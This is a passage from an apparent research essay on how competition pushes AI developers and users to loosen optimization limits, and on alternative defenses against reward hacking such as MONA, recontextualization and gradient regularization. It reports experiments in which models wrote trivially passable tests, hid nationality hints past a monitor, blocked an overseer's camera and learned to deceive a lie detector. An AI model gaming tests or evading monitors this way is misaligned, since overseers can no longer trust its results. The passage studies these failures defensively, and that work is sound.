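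Microsoft has drafted a rule that is closer to an optimization limit. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the company's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft intended to keep people in control and to guide the development of models from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used it in training. If a model could finish 4% of its tasks only by working around a rule, obeying the rule would lower its completion rate by four percentage points. For a model that would otherwise finish every task, that is about the largest loss a developer would accept alone in the example with m = 5. Microsoft's commitment to the rule will be tested when it has to compare a trained model that obeys the code with rivals that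 finish more tasks.

Anthropic has also recently taken a costly step in the other direction. On November 30, 2026, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A few days earlier, OpenAI had told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, titled a section "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

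*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped after the delay. This is weak evidence that investors don't punish restraint, because many things affect a share price and investors may expect the delay to be short. A delay is also easier to sustain than an optimization limit. During a delay, the company keeps selling its existing models at full strength, whereas a limit makes the product weaker in every comparison a customer runs.

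### What users can change

Users also have reasons to loosen a limit, and they usually bear even less of the harm than developers do. They judge a system by its failures, which makes the performance lost to a modest limit look large. Suppose a limited system completes 90% of a user's tasks and an unrestricted rival completes 95%. The limited system completes about 5% fewer tasks, but it leaves the user with twice as many failures.

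An effort setting is often the easiest thing to change. Several companies that sell access to language models let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning lets the model consider more approaches and discard the weaker ones, which can amount to stronger selection within a single answer. If the developer limits only the final choice among complete answers, q does not reflect this extra selection.

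Users are most tempted to use repeated sampling, the simplest outer search, when they can rank the results by running a program or checking a number. A hundred answers are less useful to someone who wants business advice, because they are harder to rank.

Switching to another provider requires even less technical skill. It also weakens the protection that the developer's limit gives everyone else. The users who leave are those whose tasks the limit obstructs most, including people attempting the rare, difficult tasks for which strong selection is most dangerous. The developer loses their revenue, and the dangerous use continues with another provider.

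Users can completely remove a limit from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A quantile rule is normally a separate program that filters the model's outputs, so users who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. A limit built in through training is harder to remove because users have to retrain the model on a proxy goal of their own, though they can set the drift penalty to zero. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot take them back or change the limit on existing copies.

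Even if most users never change the setting, the few who do can account for most of the possible harm. Suppose that 95% of jobs run at q = 0.1 and 5% run at q = 0.001. The ceiling on average hidden cost is then about 60 times the base distribution's average, and the loosened jobs account for 84% of that ceiling. A developer that reports only the typical setting would understate the risk.

### What can hold a limit in place

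The pressure to loosen a limit weakens when customers can see the damage. Shah and colleagues note that safety is part of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent. Loophole-seeking is often an ordinary product defect. A coding agent that passes its tests with a trick gives the customer a broken program, and the customer can complain or leave. Where stronger selection produces more broken programs, as it did with some of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested, competition should push a developer towards a stricter limit.

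Whether competition loosens limits depends on who notices the resulting failures. Suppose an average job is worth 1 to the customer. Loosening the limit raises this to 1.1, but one job in fifty causes damage worth 10. If the damage falls on the customer, the average value drops to 0.9, and the customer prefers the limited system. If it falls on someone else or appears years later, the customer sees 1.1 and prefers the loosened system. Competition can therefore leave or even reward loopholes that customers don't notice, while removing those they find.

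Some buyers do insist on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless both performance and safety are high. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes confidence in reliable and secure operation as increasingly necessary for broad adoption. Microsoft has an interest in appearing responsible, but its statement is consistent with large customers asking about reliability before they sign a contract. A safer design also need not perform worse. Shah and colleagues point out that models that write out their reasoning perform better and are easier to oversee. Competition gives developers no reason to drop such a safeguard.

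In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that competition can also raise standards. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press can have a similar effect. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei is an interested party, and he also calls the race to the bottom "very real". The mechanism also requires a practice that outsiders can see, and a company can more easily show them a published safety test than a value of q.

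Laws can discourage developers from loosening limits. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. None of these laws sets a quantile or a drift penalty, but a developer that has to assess and report its risks may find it harder to loosen a limit quietly. Penalties may still be small compared with the gain from loosening. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the two-developer example with m = 5, a developer dropping a limit that reduces performance by 10% has a turnover of about $63 billion, so the largest fine would be about $1.9 billion. Together with the $5 billion in expected losses, that is still well below the $12.9 billion gain. The Commission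 can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a developer far more.

Liability works differently, because it makes a developer pay for harm to others. If courts made each developer in the example pay the $5 billion that its accidents cost its rival, the largest stable performance loss at m = 5 would rise from 3.9% to about 7.8%. Liability has this effect only if victims can trace the harm to a particular system and the developer can afford to pay, and neither is likely for the largest disasters.

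An agreement among developers removes the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival if it covers what they compete on. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up. Gan also finds that when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A rule on optimization limits would face the same problem if it required companies to document their settings but let them choose any value.

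Such a rule would also need inspectors who can see the settings. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with that access could read the value of q, check which model serves as the reference and count the runs in an outer search. If evaluators at rival companies did the same and published what they found, a developer could keep its limit without guessing whether its rivals had dropped theirs.

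## Protections that may cost less than a limit

An optimization limit restricts a system on every task, including the many that have no loophole, which is why Shah and colleagues expected limits to reduce performance too much. Other methods target loophole-seeking more directly, by changing what training reinforces or how much the system relies on its score. If they work, a developer could remove a limit without the system going back to exploiting loopholes.

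### Changing what training reinforces

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and training credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. A model can therefore learn an early step whose only use is to set up a loophole later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method from Google DeepMind that removes this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training rewards an action a in situation s only with

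$$r_{\mathrm{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings, each with a loophole. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. An automatic overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests, so the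 protection did not reduce performance on the true goal.

In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which got past a monitor that looked for mentions of it. The MONA model did give up reward in this setting, but only the unwanted reward from using nationality. It scored about as well as possible without that information.

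The remaining setting was a small grid world in which an agent pushes a block into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can block the camera and score twice. It found this trick more often when it was trained to look more steps ahead. When the approval was noisier, it had to look further ahead to do the task at all. The horizon is therefore a setting much like q, and a short horizon hurts task performance more when the overseer's approval is noisy.

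MONA gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players at first took for a blunder. But they prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert, so MONA need not be worse than imitation. They advise against using MONA on current systems, for which they prefer more monitoring.

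The method also does not prevent loopholes that take a single step, so a model could still write code that recognizes the listed test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The protection failed when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish each case and used its score as the approval, and the hints about nationality came back. A further experiment with bidding agents was inconclusive because ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

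Recontextualization, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, leaves the reward alone and changes the prompts:

1. The model answers a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, for example by asking it to be honest.
2. The usual, flawed reward scores the answers.
3. Training updates the model as if it had given those answers to a more permissive prompt, such as one that tells it to lie.

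When a prompt invites the model to lie, training on an honest answer teaches it to be honest despite the invitation. If a lie earns a high reward, training associates the lie with a prompt that allowed it, so the model should be less likely to lie when the prompt doesn't allow it.

One test of recontextualization used a reward that favoured lies unless a detector caught them, and the detector caught only 70%. Standard training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. Recontextualization, which generates answers under an honest prompt and trains on them under a neutral one, lowered it by 1.7 points. A KL penalty strong enough to stop the deception also held back the reward, and the recontextualized models earned more. This is the most direct evidence that a targeted method can reduce performance less than a limit does. In a coding task where one of the three visible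 tests was wrong, standard training led the model to fit the wrong test in up to about a third of its answers, compared with about 11% for the best recontextualized version.

Recontextualization does worse than standard training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and reached a true reward of 1.90. Recontextualization reduced deception to 6.0% and reached 1.71, about 10% less. It also made models somewhat worse at following instructions, which is unsurprising when training pairs honest answers with a request to lie. The developer needs some idea of the likely misbehaviour, although a vague one may be enough. In one test, a prompt that invited the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria in general worked better than one that named the exact trick.

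### Changing how far the system trusts its score

Some loopholes are narrow peaks in the reward. A wrong answer with odd formatting may fool a judge, while nearly the same answer without the formatting does not. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training away from such peaks by penalizing steepness. Training looks for model parameters φ that maximize

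$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

where J is the average proxy reward, the second term is the squared steepness of J, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each update, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference shows which direction leads to flatter ground. In one set-up this lengthened an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so training slowed down by only about 1%.

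The table compares it with a KL penalty and with no penalty. The first row shows how often a separate AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the other rows show accuracy on GSM8K.

| Task, source of reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests, learned reward model, 3 billion parameters | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
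| GSM8K, exact check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the most relevant to what happens when a developer drops a limit. The model's accuracy was 37.5% before training. With no penalty, the model learned to satisfy the judge and lost nearly all of that accuracy. Accuracy rose with the KL penalty, and rose more when gradient regularization replaced it. In this experiment, the model exploited loopholes only when the limit was dropped without a replacement.

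Ackermann and colleagues also complicate the case against moving the reference model. They found that periodically resetting it raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate in summarization from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a separate reward model. Lowering β did not match this, although they agree that the two methods are equivalent in theory. Their explanation is that a long round of training brings the model to a flatter region, where the proxy is more accurate, before the reset lets the model move on. Resets helped in three of the four models they tried.

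The method does not protect against broad loopholes, such as flattery that might win approval in many different wordings. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could favour a flat but wrong region, though they did not see this happen. Their theory also assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas words are discrete.

With best-of-n, a developer can mark down unfamiliar answers instead. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The program then picks the answer y with the highest value of

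$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2,$$

where r̂ is the proxy score, T(y) is the reward model's representation, P(y) is the prediction and λ sets the strength. The additional computation is about as much as scoring the answers a second time. Yu and colleagues argue that a rule limiting the whole distribution is too conservative because it also holds back unusual answers that are good.

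They tested it on GSM8K, harder math problems and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They had trained the small network only on GSM8K.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score, at the best n | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Proxy score, n = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Proxy score and familiarity, n = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone, n = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

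The first row shows what a perfectly chosen cap on n would achieve. On GSM8K, marking down unfamiliar answers did slightly better than that cap, without anyone having to find the right n. On the other two tasks, the combined rule did worse than the cap, and the rule that ignored the proxy did best. That rule picks the most typical answer, so it is closer to a strict limit than to an alternative to one.

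Yu and colleagues mostly used OASST as the proxy, the weakest of the four reward models that Huang and colleagues tested. With the strongest, Huang and colleagues' own pessimistic rule reduced accuracy. The measure of unfamiliarity is also sensitive to network size. A larger network predicted the representations better but led to slightly worse selections, because it also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

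In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) correct the reward during training. They call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a model can follow a faulty reward but does not repair it. They assume that, for each prompt, the true rewards of all possible answers differ from the proxy rewards by at most δ in total. They then look for the mix of answers with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is how far the mix falls short of the best choice under the true reward.

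Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.2. At δ = 0.1 the method always gives the top answer. At δ = 0.5 it gives the top answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. At δ = 3 it gives the three answers about 43%, 40% and 17% of the time. A more familiar cautious method maximizes the worst-case reward, and at δ = 0.5 it gives each of the top two answers half the time. In general, this second method chooses with equal probability among some number of top-ranked answers, so in this setting it is a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution.

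Comparing these two rules therefore also compares the regret method with a simple quantilizer, and the quantilizer does worse. Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate reward model. The peak improvement was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with plain GRPO and 0.79 with worst-case reward. They also prove that the regret method does at least as well as worst-case reward whenever the proxy ranks the answers correctly. But this proof doesn't cover loopholes, which are answers that the proxy ranks too high. If the top answer in the example is a loophole, the regret method gives it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the even split.

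The test didn't include a plain KL penalty, the hedge that correcting the reward is meant to replace, so it doesn't show that the correction works better. The method also still depends on drift, since δ grows as the model moves away from its reference. The developers set the starting δ by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model, so this step requires access to one.

### Agents that aim for a target range

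Aspiration-based agents try to meet a target instead of maximizing a quantity. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) define the target as a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. The agent has a model of its task with a finite number of situations, none of which can recur, and works out which average results it can still reach from each one. At every step it chooses among actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average on target, then adjusts the target for the next step. A car painter asked for an average of 75 quality marks could choose with equal probability between a plan that yields 60 and one that yields 90. Dima and colleagues prove that the average result falls in the target set if the model is right and the target is attainable.

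Usually only a few strategies maximize a score, but many reach a moderate target, so the designers can favor cautious ones. They give up any performance above the target. If the target is 75 marks, the customer gets 75 even if the painter could have produced 95 with no additional harm. A customer can probably say how good a paint job should be, but few people could name the right target for a research project whose best result nobody can foresee.

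The guarantee covers only the average. An agent that had to restore the world's average temperature could in principle meet its target by tossing a coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. Safety criteria are meant to rule this out, but simple ones can themselves lead to extreme actions. In one example, an agent has a target of 14 apples within a week and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its targets moderate makes it pick the maximum on the first two days, and a similar rule makes it wait and then pick the maximum at the end. The basic design also doesn't stop the agent from handing its task to a maximizer, the weakness Armstrong found in satisficers.

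Jobst Heitzig, who worked on these agents, has since helped develop a design that does have something to maximize. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should softly maximize people's power to achieve a wide variety of goals. This changes the goal but keeps a limit on how hard the system pursues it.

### What a quantilizer's bound still covers

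Each of these methods depends on something about the loophole or the task that a quantilizer's bound does not require.

| Method | What has to be right | How a developer could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | The overseer's judgement of each step | Look more steps ahead, or base approval on results |
| Recontextualization | A rough idea of the misbehaviour | Use similar prompts for answering and training |
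| Gradient regularization | Loopholes are narrow peaks | Lower γ |
| Pessimistic best-of-n | Unfamiliar answers are the overrated ones | Lower λ |
| Reward correction | The proxy's ranking and the size of its error | Lower δ |
| Aspiration-based agents | The model of the task and the target | Raise the target |

None of the protections in the first five rows would catch a plan that scores well in many variations, looks like ordinary work, and does harm that the overseer doesn't foresee and no prompt mentions. A quantilizer's 1/q bound would still apply, provided that hidden costs are never negative. The experiments can't show how much this matters, because the researchers could only count failures for which they had a true score.

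The bound also has a demanding condition, which is that the base distribution must be safe. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose the right distribution and to know which quantile to allow. They object similarly to the KL penalty, because the distance it measures is not directly related to how dangerous an action is.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines pessimism with trusted mentors. Its agent treats a very large negative reward as possible, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids untried schemes because they might bring that large loss. When the result it predicts drops below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that its own policy will not cause any simply describable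 kind of event before a mentor has done so. The second guarantee needs no list of dangers, but like a quantilizer's bound, it is only as good as the behaviour of the people it relies on.

### Using both, and the pressure to loosen them

The two kinds of protection can be safer together than either is alone. Suppose 1% of base actions are loopholes that outscore all honest work. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 then chooses a loophole 10% of the time. If a corrected score pushes nine out of ten loopholes out of the top tenth, that falls to 1%. With the same corrected score but no limit beyond n = 1,000, best-of-n would still choose a loophole 63% of the time, because one base action in a thousand is still a top-scoring loophole and a sample of 1,000 will often include at least one.

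MONA and a quantile limit on each step would complement each other especially well. A limit on single steps can fail to prevent harm that comes from a pattern of many steps, as in Taylor's trading example, and MONA removes the incentive to build such patterns. The quantile would make single-step loopholes rarer, which MONA does not do. None of the experiments described here tested the combination, and MONA only removes an incentive, so the combination would not guarantee safety.

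Some experiments already combine these protections with a limit. Wang and colleagues kept GRPO's restriction on how much a single update can change the model. In the lie-detector experiment, recontextualization worked partly because of that same restriction, so much so that even irrelevant instructions could help. A developer who credited only the prompts and removed the restriction might lose some of the protection.

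A successful correction can also encourage developers to loosen the limit, a form of risk compensation. In the example above, a developer who then lowered q from 0.1 to 0.01 would bring the share of loopholes back to 10%.

Whether competition would push developers to drop these methods too depends on what they can measure. Gradient regularization and reward correction raised the true score in their tests, and pessimistic selection did so on GSM8K, so a developer with a good test of the true goal has a selfish reason to keep them. But the developer also needs such a test to choose γ, λ or δ. Without one, the developer would see only that lowering λ improves the proxy score.

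MONA is more exposed to pressure to loosen it, because it lowers the measured reward almost by definition. A developer could also weaken it gradually while still calling it MONA. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval score. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In the loosest, the overseer plays the task out in the real world and rewards the step with the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Moving towards the loosest version will generally raise the measured reward.
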